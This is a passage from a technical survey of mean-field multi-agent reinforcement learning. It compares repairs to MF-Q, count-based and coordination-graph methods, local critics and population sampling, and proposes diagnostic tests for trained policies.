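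The training rewards separate MSMF-Q from AMF-Q more clearly. Over five runs, the mean reward was 317.0 for MSMF-Q, 312.5 for AMF-Q and 301.7 for MF-Q, with standard deviations of about 1 or less. The reported p-value of 0.021 for the difference between MSMF-Q and AMF-Q doesn't match these figures, which imply a value below 0.001. The far average probably helped, but only by about 1.4 per cent.

The number of near neighbours mattered far more.

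| Near neighbours $k$ | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 273 | 286 | 306 | 315 | 326 | 334 | 340 | 337 |
| Training time per episode, relative to $k = 16$ | 88% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 108% | 115% | 127% | 140% |

The experimenters used 16 neighbours because that gave the most reward per unit of training time, although 22 neighbours gave 8 per cent more reward for 27 per cent more time. With 10 or 12 neighbours, the method scored below ordinary MF-Q. The two sets of rewards may not be exactly comparable, because this table gives the average *maximum* reward. The comparison still suggests that a badly chosen near average can lower the reward by more than a far average raises it.

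In a second experiment, 256 to 1,024 agents had to leave a railway station, modelled as a 120 × 80 grid. MSMF-Q evacuated the largest share within the time limit, followed by AMF-Q and then MF-Q. MF-Q's agents crowded around a single exit, while MSMF-Q's spread out more evenly. Two averages suit this task because an agent has to avoid both collisions with its neighbours and the exit that everyone else is heading for.

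The near neighbours in both experiments change as agents move, so neither experiment tests a fixed topology. On a circle in the Organization domain, the far average would contain the full counts if it averaged actual actions, and the near average would then add nothing relevant to the reward.

### One average for each type of agent

When neighbours have different effects, a designer can average each type separately. With $M$ types, the multi-type method of Subramanian and colleagues gives the critic $M$ mean actions:

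$$Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j_1,\dots,\bar a^j_M).$$

This solves the earlier example with neighbours A, B, C and D. It also keeps all the relevant information whenever the number of agents of each type is fixed and the reward depends only on how many of each type took each action.

Using a separate mean for each type isn't enough if the reward depends on who faces whom. Suppose two defenders each guard one attacker, and a defender succeeds by moving to the same side as its attacker. One attacker goes left and the other right, and so do the defenders. Both defenders may have guessed right or both wrong, but the mean for each type is half left and half right in either case. The derivation by Subramanian and colleagues allows for such rewards, since it averages over groups that contain one agent of each type. Replacing the groups with type means can therefore lose information even when the assumed factorisation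 is correct. A single mean doesn't have this problem with pairwise rewards, for which averaging is exact.

The number of types should reflect real differences in the reward, because each added type enlarges the critic's input space. Subramanian and colleagues say that using more types carries no risk of overfitting and only requires more computation. But in the limit, each agent is its own type and the critic takes the full joint action as input, which the mean action was supposed to avoid. With 100 neighbours and three actions, a single mean has 5,151 possible values, four types of 25 neighbours have about $1.5\times10^{10}$ combinations, and 100 types of one have about $5\times10^{47}$. A network can generalise across combinations, but it still has to learn from the same amount of experience.

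If the types are unknown, the method stores each agent's recent actions and reassigns the types at every step using K-means clustering, which sorts similar records into a chosen number of groups. This can fail if the record is short. With two actions and a record of one step, the two clusters are the agents that chose each action. Each cluster's mean is then always the same, so the critic has no information about what share of the agents chose each action. The record has to be long enough to reflect lasting differences. K-means also numbers clusters arbitrarily, so their labels have to be kept consistent from step to step.

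In the first test, four teams of 72 agents fought one another. Each team earned slightly more for killing some opponents than others, which gave the agents a reason to tell the teams apart. After 2,000 training episodes, a team trained with the multi-type method played 1,000 four-way games against teams trained with MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning, and won 60 per cent. Equal teams would each have won about a quarter. But the four teams had different reward functions and each algorithm always played the same team, so some of the advantage may have come from the team rather than the algorithm. Rotating the algorithms among the teams would have shown whether it did.

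The types describe neighbours in a moving battle, and the experiment doesn't compare topologies. Splitting the average by type also adds no information about agents not included in it.

### Giving important neighbours more weight

Weights can reflect differences of degree between neighbours, rather than only sorting them into types. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces the equal weights $1/N^j$ with weights based on each neighbour's estimated causal effect. The critic still uses a single average of the same length, but estimating an effect for every neighbour at every step takes extra computation.

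Unequal weights can keep one important agent's action identifiable in the average. If a worker's supervisor has a weight of 0.7 and three colleagues have 0.1 each, the supervisor's action has a share of at least 0.7 whatever the colleagues do, and no other action can have more than 0.3.

Positive weights show how much an agent matters but not in which direction. In the example with A, B, C and D, all four neighbours matter equally, so a correct measure of importance gives each a weight of 0.25. The average is then the same as before, and the agent still can't tell the two situations apart. The same problem arises when an ally and an enemy are equally important, and in that case using separate means is a better fix than weighting.

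One way to weight neighbours is to estimate each one's effect by replacing the mean action with that neighbour's action and measuring how much the agent's policy changes. But two neighbours that took the same action then always get the same weight, so the weighted average depends only on how many neighbours took each action. It can emphasise unusual actions but can't show which neighbour took them. To show that, the weights must also depend on something like the neighbour's position, type or identity.

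Attention has the same limits as other positive weights, but it performed well in the battles above, where nearby and distant enemies differ in importance and AMF-Q beat MF-Q in 82 per cent of games. If a designer applies attention to the whole population, it can also help with missing agents, because the network can learn which of them matter. The network then has to score every ordered pair of agents, which is 9,900 scores per step for 100 agents and nearly a million for 1,000.

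### Agents with policies of their own

Sometimes the agents differ in their own goals or abilities, so a single shared policy doesn't suit them all. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* drops the assumption that agents are indistinguishable. Each agent learns its own policy from local observations and relies on its own estimate $\hat a^j$ of the mean action, so its Q-function becomes

$$Q^j(s,a^j,\hat a^j).$$

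The paper proves a fixed-point result for a Q-learning version. It also addresses the circular dependence between policies and mean actions described earlier, because an agent that predicts the current mean can act without waiting for the others. However, in a population of 100, each network learns from a hundredth of the data that a shared network would receive.

An agent that has its own network but still uses one estimated average has the same difficulty as before in separating the effects of an ally and an enemy. A prediction from local observations may also lack information about distant agents. In the Organization domain, an agent could learn what the population usually does when there are *several* orders, but not whether *group* is ahead by one agent this time.

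### Neighbours that an agent can't see

MF-Q needs an exact mean action, which an agent can't compute if it sees only some of the agents it should average. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian et al. (2021) therefore have each agent keep a probability distribution over the mean action. They consider agents that see a fixed neighbourhood and agents whose view of others is partly random.

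For a fixed neighbourhood, the usual distribution is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over lists of proportions. If the agent has seen the $L$ available actions $c_1,\dots,c_L$ times, it believes that the proportions $\theta$ follow

$$\theta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta_1+c_1,\dots,\eta_L+c_L), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta_m] = \frac{\eta_m+c_m}{\sum_i(\eta_i+c_i)}.$$

The $\eta$ values act like counts of actions the agent saw before it observed any others. With $\eta = 1$ for each of *self*, *balance* and *group*, an agent that sees two others choose *group* expects 60 per cent of the population to do so, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If it sees 20 agents who all choose *group*, it expects 91 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. An ordinary mean action would be 100 per cent *group* in both cases. The distribution therefore keeps some information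 about how many agents were visible, which an average loses.

However, it assumes that the visible agents are a representative sample. Neighbours that influence each other are not, as the calculation with correlated neighbours showed, so the agent becomes too confident. More importantly, the distribution comes entirely from actions the agent has seen. On a circle of 100 agents, the method uses two observations to make a cautious guess about the other 97, but it adds no information about what they did.

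*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) combines the Dirichlet estimate with attention, so an agent can give more weight to the agents it considers relevant. In its example of two teams in battle, an agent observes friendly agents and estimates the probability of moving in each of four directions. Observations of friendly agents alone are an unrepresentative sample. If the enemy follows a different strategy, they are little help in predicting the enemy's moves, however the agent weights them.

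### Passing information between agents

Communication can give an agent information from agents that no one nearby can see. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026), agents estimate the population mean field from local observations and improve the estimate by exchanging messages. Their policies can then respond to the state of the whole population. These agents estimate a distribution of states rather than a mean action, but agents could share actions in the same way.

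How long this takes depends on the communication network. In the simplest scheme, agents forward labelled reports one link per round. With 100 agents, everyone has heard from everyone else after the following numbers of rounds.

| Communication network | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 |
| Star | 2 |
| Binary tree | 12 |
| 10 × 10 lattice | 18 |
| Circle | 50 |

The star is fast because its centre forwards everything, but this also makes the centre a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Agents can keep messages short by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours' instead of forwarding 100 labelled reports, but this can be much slower. On the circle, if each agent gives equal weight to its own estimate and its two neighbours', the slowest part of the error takes about 1,750 rounds to shrink by a factor of ten. If agents can communicate for only a few rounds, they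 may therefore still have only a local average.

The agents also exchange information about their policies. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, networked agents outperformed independent agents and even those with a central learner. An earlier paper, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023), gives sample guarantees between those for central and independent learning, depending on the network's structure and the number of communication rounds. It also reports that networked agents coped better with learning failures and changes in population size. Both advantages come partly from sharing policies, so they don't measure the benefit of a better mean-field estimate alone.

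In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), agents communicate with their neighbours to estimate the population's average reward, so that they can learn to raise everyone's reward instead of only their own. The estimate has to include rewards from far enough away, because one agent's choice can affect the whole population. For example, under the reconstructed payoffs for the Organization domain, if 51 of 100 agents choose *group* and 49 choose *self*, one agent switching from *group* to *self* creates a tie and lowers everyone's bonus by 1.

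| Reward that the agent tries to raise | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Its own | +3 |
| Average of itself and its two neighbours on a circle | +0.33 |
| Average of all 100 agents | −0.96 |

An average over three agents still makes a switch look beneficial even though it leaves the organisation 96 worse off in total. The average has to include at least five agents for the switch's estimated effect to have the correct sign.

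The same paper also found that a smaller communication radius can speed up convergence in one class of games, while still doing better than independent learning. This can be consistent with the advice to gather information from further away, because the radius also limits how quickly policies spread. If agents copy the best policy they hear about, a large radius could make the whole population adopt one policy too early, though the finding doesn't establish that this explains the faster convergence. A designer could use a small radius for sharing policies and many rounds of communication for estimating the mean.

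### Which repair fits which fault

When an agent's reward scope exceeds its neighbourhood, a repair can help only if it brings in outside information, through a larger neighbourhood, a far average, a sample of the population or communication. Types, causal weights, separate policies and a Dirichlet estimate can't do this if they use only the neighbours' actions. The agents move in all the battle and evacuation experiments, so none of these experiments repeats He and colleagues' comparison of fixed topologies.

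| Fault | Repair | Main evidence | Can it help with a reward scope beyond the neighbourhood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant agents are missing | Average over the whole reward scope | Optimum in the Organization domain with a mean over everyone | Yes |
| Relevant agents are missing, but averaging everyone is too costly | Average over a sample of the population | Sampling error falls with sample size | Yes, but not when a narrow majority matters |
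| Both nearby and distant agents matter | A near and a far average | 58% of 50 battles against attention to nearby agents alone; 1.4% more training reward | Yes, through the far average |
| Neighbours have different kinds of effect | One mean per type | 60% of games between four teams | No, unless the types cover the whole population |
| Some neighbours matter more | Attention or causal weights | Attention won 82% of 50 battles against MF-Q | No, unless the weights cover the whole population |
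| Agents have different goals or abilities | A separate policy and estimated mean for each agent | A fixed-point result for Q-learning | No, unless local observations reveal what distant agents do |
| Some neighbours are out of sight | A distribution over the mean action | The estimate reflects how many agents are visible | No |
| The population is out of sight | Communication over a network | Networked agents beat independent and central learners, partly by sharing policies | Yes, with enough rounds |

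## Using counts, coordination graphs or local critics instead of a mean action

A designer can replace the mean action in four ways. An agent can count the actions of the whole population, work out a joint action from the links between agents, keep full information about nearby agents, or learn from a small sample of the population. Counting and sampling suit interchangeable agents, however many links they have. The other two keep track of which agent did what, but they require too much computation unless the graph is sparse.

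### Building a distribution over configurations

With 99 other agents and three actions, there are 5,050 configurations. Ten actions, as in Gaussian Squeeze, give about 3.9 trillion. A critic can still take ten counts as its input, but an agent that has to estimate which configuration occurred can't consider them all.

Agents in the Organization domain need such an estimate because they see one another's actions imperfectly. He and colleagues therefore built IA2C++, a version of IA2C for large populations. Each agent's beliefs about another agent's model give a probability for each action that agent might take. A dynamic programme, which comes from work by Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat on action-graph games, combines these probabilities one agent at a time:

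1. Start with the configuration (0, 0, 0), which has probability 1.
2. Take the next agent. For each configuration so far and each action the agent might take, add one to the count for that action and multiply the two probabilities.
3. If several routes lead to the same configuration, add their probabilities. Return to step 2 until no agents are left.

Suppose there are three other agents. Agent 1 chooses *self* or *group* with probability 0.5 each, agent 2 chooses *self* with probability 0.2 and *group* with 0.8, and agent 3 chooses *balance* or *group* with probability 0.5 each. The counts below are in the order *self*, *balance*, *group*.

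| Agents included | Configurations and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0,0) 0.5; (0,0,1) 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (2,0,0) 0.1; (1,0,1) 0.5; (0,0,2) 0.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (2,1,0) 0.05; (2,0,1) 0.05; (1,1,1) 0.25; (1,0,2) 0.25; (0,1,2) 0.2; (0,0,3) 0.2 |

In the second row, (1,0,1) has probability 0.5 because it can arise in two ways, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Merging such cases keeps the table small. For 99 agents with three actions, the programme makes about 500,000 updates instead of listing $1.7\times10^{47}$ joint actions.

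The resulting distribution contains more information than an expected mean. Here *group* has the highest expected count, at 1.8 against 0.7 for *self* and 0.5 for *balance*, but the distribution shows that it leads with probability only 0.65, ties with probability 0.25 and trails with probability 0.1. However, the programme multiplies the agents' probabilities, so it assumes that they choose independently given the beliefs.

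### From the distribution to the critic

IA2C++ uses this distribution to update its beliefs about the other agents. It compares each possible configuration with the agent's noisy private observation, and adjusts the probability of each candidate model. It then samples a model and an action for every other agent, counts the actions, and passes the predicted configuration $\mathcal{C}$ to the critic. The critic estimates the *advantage* of the agent's own action,

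$$A = r + \gamma Q(o',a',\mathcal{C}') - Q(o,a,\mathcal{C}),$$

averaged over sampled steps, where $o$ is the public observation and primes mark the next step. A positive advantage makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. The actor itself doesn't receive the configuration, so a trained agent needs no counts at run time.

The printed formula for the belief update has a mistake that would make the private observation useless. When it updates the belief about one agent, it uses a distribution over configurations that already includes that agent. The observation then changes the weight of all that agent's possible actions by the same factor, which cancels out. If the learner in the example sees the configuration (1,1,1) without noise, agent 3 must have chosen *balance*, because the other two never do, but the printed formula leaves the probability of that action at 0.5. The correct calculation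 leaves out each agent in turn. For agent 3, it builds the distribution for agents 1 and 2 alone and then adds each possible action of agent 3.

### Noisy counts and a learned summary

The first version of IA2C++ needs a ready-made set of candidate models for every agent. He and colleagues (2022) replace these models with a single Dirichlet distribution over the action probabilities of the whole population. Many true configurations could have produced the same noisy observation, so the exact belief after seeing it is a mixture of many Dirichlet distributions. They approximate this mixture with one distribution by adding a single set of estimated counts.

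One way to get these counts is to correct for the known error rate. If each observation is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors split evenly between the other two actions, a true share $x$ appears on average as $0.8x + 0.1(1-x)$. An apparent share of 45 per cent then corresponds to a true share of 50 per cent. When about half of 99 agents choose *group*, the corrected count has a standard deviation of 5 agents. With 999 agents it is 16, a smaller share of the population but more agents. A larger population may therefore not help when the best policy depends on a majority of one.

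A single distribution for everyone also can't represent fixed roles. Suppose 49 of the other agents always choose *self* and 50 always choose *group*. Accurate separate models of each agent would predict these actions exactly. If the learner instead samples 99 actions from the population's shares, *group* has a majority in only about 54 per cent of such samples. This may be one reason for the high variance that He and colleagues later found in the Dirichlet version. They give two other reasons: the model can't predict an action with certainty even when only one is optimal, and its predictions change sharply while it has few observations.

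The newer method, latent IA2C, trains an *encoder-decoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses information and the other reconstructs the relevant parts. The encoder takes the public and private observations, the agent's own action and the current estimate of the population's action distribution, and compresses them into 32 numbers. The critic receives these numbers instead of the configuration. The decoder uses them to predict the next public observation and the updated action distribution. One term in the training loss keeps the predicted distribution close to the explicit Dirichlet update.

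In the Organization domain with 30 and 100 agents, latent IA2C reached the optimum after about 3 million steps, while the Dirichlet version took more than 4.5 million to converge. Latent IA2C's variance was also 32 per cent lower on average. Without the part of the loss that follows the Dirichlet update, latent IA2C didn't reach the optimum within 5 million steps. Although it needed fewer steps, it took roughly an hour longer to train than the Dirichlet version because of its extra network (about 9 hours with 30 agents and 13 hours with 100 on a four-core computer). In a battle with ten agents on each side, latent IA2C won about 80 per cent of games after 2 million steps, and the Dirichlet version needed nearly twice as many steps to do as well.

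The newer method estimates the population's action distribution, which consists of proportions. It still reached the optimum with 100 agents, which is further evidence that covering the whole population matters more than using counts. The comparison by He and colleagues didn't include a learner with an ordinary mean action.

### Choosing a joint action along the links

Counts don't help when it matters which agent takes which action. A *coordination graph* instead gives each linked pair of agents its own value function, and the best joint action is the one with the highest total value. *Variable elimination*, which Guestrin, Koller and Parr applied to multi-agent planning in 2001, finds this action without trying every combination.

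He and colleagues use the method on the diamond of four workers described earlier. If $f$ is the value of a pair, the task is to maximise

$$f(a_1,a_2)+f(a_2,a_3)+f(a_3,a_4)+f(a_4,a_1).$$

Worker 4 appears only in the last two terms. One can therefore work out its best action for each combination of actions by workers 1 and 3, and replace the two terms with a table,

$$e_4(a_1,a_3)=\max_{a_4}\big[f(a_3,a_4)+f(a_4,a_1)\big].$$

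The pair values reconstructed earlier for the diamond give the following table. The order of workers 1 and 3 doesn't matter.

| Workers 1 and 3 | Best action for worker 4 | $e_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| *self*, *self* | *group* | 12 |
| *self*, *balance* | *group* | 11 |
| *self*, *group* | *group* | 10 |
| *balance*, *balance* | *group* | 10 |
| *balance*, *group* | *balance* or *group* | 9 |
| *group*, *group* | *self* | 12 |

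The next step eliminates worker 3 in the same way. For example, if worker 1 chooses *self* and worker 2 chooses *group*, worker 3 does best with *self*, which gives $6+12=18$. Eliminating worker 2 then shows that if worker 1 chooses *self*, worker 2 should choose *group*, for a total of $6+18=24$. No other choice by worker 1 gives a higher total. Reading the choices back through the tables gives the joint action (*self*, *group*, *self*, *group*).

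This maximises the sum exactly but still misses the organisation's true optimum. To represent the real group reward, each term has to include all four workers. Eliminating worker 4 then requires a table over the other three, which takes as much work as checking all 81 joint actions. He and colleagues avoid the larger table by using, for any worker a step doesn't cover, the action that is best for that step. They report the right answer for the diamond, but the shortcut isn't reliable in general, because two steps can use different actions for the same worker.

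### Why width matters more than the number of agents

Eliminating an agent creates a table over all the agents still connected to it, including any linked to it by earlier eliminations. The *width* of a graph is the number of agents in the largest such table under the best elimination order. With three actions, a table over $w$ agents has $3^w$ entries.

| Topology with 100 agents | Width | Entries in the largest table |
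|---|---|---|
| Tree or star | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | 2 | 9 |
| 10 × 10 lattice | 10 | 59,049 |
| Fully connected | 99 | $1.7\times10^{47}$ |

The elimination order can greatly affect the amount of computation. On a star, it is better to eliminate the outer agents first, because starting with the centre would link all 99 of them to one another. On a circle of 100 agents, the calculation takes only 2,658 evaluations of possible actions.

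Coordination graphs therefore need the least computation on the topologies where He and colleagues' mean-field learners did badly, and are impossible to use on the one where those learners did well. This doesn't make them a solution to those failures, because the graph has to connect the agents that the reward links, and in the Organization domain the reward links every agent to every other.

When the pair values are unknown, a neural network can learn them from rewards. On graphs with a large width, *message passing* can replace exact elimination. Neighbours repeatedly exchange the best values they can achieve for each action, which gives an exact result on a tree but an approximate one on a graph with loops. With either method, the agents have to communicate or use a central coordinator whenever they act, unless they have trained separate policies to imitate the result.

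Other learned methods give up some of this structure. Value-decomposition networks add up a separate value for each agent, which amounts to a coordination graph without links. Each agent can then choose its action alone, but the sum can't represent cases where one agent's best action depends on another's. In 2021, Rahman and colleagues proposed graph-based policy learning, which learns how other agents' actions affect one agent's return and predicts those actions with a graph neural network. They caution that it may not scale beyond a handful of agents.

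### Keeping only the agents within a few steps

A local critic keeps complete information about nearby agents and ignores the rest. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study systems in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states, and its reward depends on its own state and action. The agents aim to maximise their average reward, and each chooses its actions using only its own state.

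In such a system, influence travels one link per time step. A change more than $\kappa$ links away can't affect an agent's reward until step $\kappa+1$, by which time discounting has reduced its importance. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the most that the change can alter the agent's Q-value is

$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

This is an example of *exponential decay*, meaning that agents more than $\kappa$ links away have an influence of at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$ for some constant $c$ and some $\rho$ below 1 (here, $\rho=\gamma$). A critic that uses only the states and actions within $\kappa$ links can therefore be accurate to within the same bound.

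The training algorithm also differs from MF-Q in that each agent updates its policy using the critics of all agents within $\kappa$ links, so it learns to raise their rewards as well as its own. With $\kappa=0$, the method becomes independent learning. The agents exchange information within $\kappa$ links during training but need no communication afterwards. Qu, Wierman and Li prove that the policies approach a stationary point, with an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Small policy changes bring almost no improvement at such a point, but it may not be the group optimum.

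Discounting alone gives a weak guarantee, as the table shows for a circle of 100 agents with two states and three actions each. The errors are fractions of the highest possible Q-value when $\gamma=0.9$. The last column assumes that influence also halves with each step, for reasons unrelated to discounting.

| $\kappa$ | Other agents included | Entries in one critic's table | Error bound from discounting alone | Error bound if influence also halves |
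|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 216 | 81% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 280,000 | 66% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 20 | $2.2\times10^{16}$ | 31% | below 0.01% |
| 43 | 86 | $5\times10^{67}$ | 1% | almost 0 |

If influence faded only through discounting, each critic would have to include most of the circle to guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent. The method is practical when influence also fades for another reason, or when the discount factor is low. It also needs a sparse graph. On a star, the centre's critic includes every agent even with $\kappa=1$, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity is exponential again on dense graphs.

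They also say that the model extends to rewards and transitions that depend on neighbours' actions, and to policies that depend on neighbours' states. If an implementation uses all of these together, influence can travel two links per step, because an agent's transition depends on its neighbour's action, which depends on a state one link further away. The guaranteed decay per link is then weaker, with a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$, or about 0.95 instead of 0.9.

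### When distance doesn't help

Without discounting, an agent's influence can stay the same at any distance. One example is a line of agents in which each one copies the previous state of the agent to its left. The first agent's state is good or bad. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that a coin flip resets it, and otherwise it stays the same. Every agent earns 1 for each step in a good state. If the first agent starts in a good state instead of a bad one, each agent further along eventually gains an expected total of 100, however far away it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is about $9.2\times0.9^d$ at a distance of $d$ links, close to the maximum the discounted bound allows.

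*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that rules out such chains. The condition uses numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much an agent's next-state distribution can change, with one number for a change in each neighbour's state and one for a change in the agent's own state and action. If these numbers add up to at most $\rho<1$ for every agent, influence decays at rate $\rho$ without discounting and at rate $\gamma\rho$ with discounting. The last column of the table uses this result with $\rho=0.5$.

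The condition is hard to meet. The sum is 1 in the line of copying agents. It also reaches 1 for an agent whose action fully determines its next state, even without counting its neighbours. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, for exponential decay, which held widely in the 2020 paper's simulations of ten agents on a line with random transition probabilities.

The same paper uses graph colouring to argue that decay can't hold in general. Each agent chooses a colour and earns a reward when it differs from all its neighbours' colours. Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard with three or more colours, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every graph. But the agents' policies in this example ignore the state, so changing an agent's current colour affects only its direct neighbours, and only briefly. The example therefore doesn't show distant influence. A local critic would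 be accurate here, but the agents could still get stuck with a poor colouring.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) extends local critics to objectives other than a sum of rewards. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) rely on the result that discounting guarantees decay at rate $\gamma$. These methods don't help in the Organization domain, because distant agents there affect the reward immediately.

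### Learning with a sample of the population

Local critics fail on a star because the centre has too many neighbours, but if those neighbours are interchangeable, a sample of them may be enough. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider one global agent and $n$ local agents that all work towards the same reward,

$$r(s,a)=r_g(s_g,a_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i).$$

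Here $g$ marks the global agent, whose next state depends only on its own state and action. A local agent's next state depends on its own state, its own action and the global agent's state. Local agents therefore affect one another only through the global agent, which takes their states into account when it acts.

SUBSAMPLE-MFQ learns a Q-function for a smaller system with the global agent and $k$ local agents. When the full system runs, the global agent draws a new random sample of $k$ local agents at every step and acts as if they were the whole population. Each local agent does the same with a sample made up of itself and $k-1$ others. If a local agent has two states and three actions, the Q-table grows with $k^6$, so using 20 local agents instead of 100 makes it about 15,600 times smaller.

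With enough training samples, the value lost compared with the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2}\Big(\frac1k-\frac1n+\frac1{nk}\Big)}+\frac4{\sqrt k},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $S_l$ local states, $A_l$ local actions and $A_g$ global actions,

$$\Lambda=\ln(40\,R\,S_l\,A_l\,A_g)+\big(A_l+\tfrac12\big)\ln k+2\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

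Since $\Lambda$ grows only with the logarithm of $k$, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, even if $n$ is huge.

The bound shows how quickly the loss should shrink as $k$ grows, but it is too loose to estimate the actual loss. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, and two local states and three actions for every agent, the highest possible value is 10, but the bound is 67 when 20 of 100 agents are sampled. Even when all 100 are sampled, it is about 4. In a very large population, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require sampling about 280,000 agents. Anand and colleagues report that the learned policies improved steadily in their experiments as $k$ approached $n$, so simulation is a better way to choose $k$.

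One of their examples is Gaussian Squeeze, but its reward isn't an average of separate local rewards, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

Influence in this model forms a star with the global agent at the centre, but the model differs from He and colleagues' star in two ways. The reward splits into a separate term for each local agent instead of depending on a majority. A local agent also sees the global agent's state and a sample of the other local agents, not just the centre's action. SUBSAMPLE-MFQ would supply some of the missing information on the Organization star, but the theorem wouldn't apply.

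Eck and colleagues use sampling in a similar way for planning, and their formula gives a more practical guide to sample size. To estimate the share of 50 neighbours taking an action to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, an agent has to model 34 of them. With 1,000 neighbours, it has to model 90. Sampling therefore reduces the share of neighbours to be modelled far more in large neighbourhoods than in small ones. If agents belong to different types, the agent needs a separate sample for each type.

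### Choosing a method

The reward scope is the first thing to check, as with repairs to MF-Q. In the table, "local" means that rewards and transitions depend only on direct neighbours.

| Reward scope | Degree | Are the agents interchangeable? | What agents can observe | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Any | Yes | Neighbours' actions | An ordinary mean action, plus the number of neighbours if it varies |
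| Local, with influence that fades quickly | Low | No | States and actions within $\kappa$ links during training | A local critic |
| Local, with actions that must fit together | Low, on a graph of small width | No | Messages from neighbours whenever they act | A coordination graph |
| Whole population | Any | Yes | Everyone's actions during training | Counts or a population mean |
| Whole population | Any | Yes | Everyone's actions, with errors | IA2C++ or latent IA2C |
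| Whole population | Any | Only within each type | Everyone's actions and types | Separate counts for each type |
| A separate reward for each local agent, plus one global agent | High for the global agent | Yes, apart from the global agent | The global agent's state and a random sample of local agents | Subsampling |
| Whole population | High | No | Any | None of these at scale, unless the reward has some further structure |

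## Testing a trained policy on its own topology

The choice of method depends on the reward scope, which can be hard to determine from a complicated simulator's code. Six tests can reveal it and show how much reward a mean-field policy is missing. It makes sense to run them in this order because the first needs no retraining and the second needs only a small training run.

### Step 1: Measure what the mean action leaves out

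To test a trained policy, an experimenter freezes it and saves a state of the simulator. They then fix one agent's action and the mean action given to the critic, vary the other agents' actions in every way that keeps that mean, and record the agent's reward. If the reward still varies, the critic's inputs don't determine it.

Suppose that six agents on a circle each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns 1 if exactly three choose 1. If an agent that chose 1 sees a neighbour mean of 0.5, one of its two neighbours also chose 1. The team then earns 1 only if exactly one of the three unseen agents chose 1. This has probability 3/8, so the variance of the reward is $\tfrac38\times\tfrac58=\tfrac{15}{64}$. A mean over all five other agents would remove this variance. If each agent instead earns 1 for every neighbour that matches it, its own action and the neighbour mean determine its reward.

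The table gives the share of the reward's variance that remains on average, once the agent's own action and the mean are fixed.

| Agents in the mean | Pay for exactly three 1s | Pay for each matching neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The two neighbours | 95% | 0% |
| The four within two links | 73% | 50% |
| All five | 0% | 60% |

A global mean is therefore not always better. Averaging over all values of the mean also matters. For example, if two of the four agents within two links choose 1, the variance in the first task is 1/4, slightly more than the 15/64 above, even though the wider mean is better on average.

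With three measurements, one can find out where the remaining variance comes from:

1. Repeat the same joint action. Any variation is noise in the simulator, which no summary of actions can remove.
2. Fix each neighbour's action and redraw the actions of all other agents. The additional variance comes from missing agents.
3. Fix only the mean, so that neighbours can also swap actions. The additional variance comes from averaging.

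If $\mathbf{a}^{\mathcal N}$ is the list of the neighbours' actions, and the state, own action and mean action are fixed throughout, the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\mathbf a)\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\mathbf a]\mid\mathbf a^{\mathcal N})\big]}_{\text{missing agents}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\mathbf a^{\mathcal N}]\big)}_{\text{averaging}}.$$

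For the agent above, the three parts are 0, 15/64 and 0. In the earlier example of an ally and an enemy, all the variance would be in the third part.

This test works only if the other agents' actions vary. If all six agents have learned always to choose 1, the reward is always 0, so it has no variance even though the critic still lacks information. It is therefore best to run the test once with the trained policy and once with random actions. To detect delayed effects, the test can use the total reward over the next few steps instead of the immediate reward. It helps to lengthen that period gradually, because Schmidt and Cui show that with each added step, agents one link further away can matter.

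A policy can be good even when the remaining variance is high, because agents can learn fixed roles that need no information about one another. The next step therefore tests the policy itself.

### Step 2: Solve a small instance exactly

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) points out that without a known optimum, one can only compare algorithms with one another. It therefore constructs problems whose optimal policy is known in advance. For an existing task, one can train on a version small enough to solve by checking every joint action. The six-agent task has 64 joint actions, of which 20 earn the reward.

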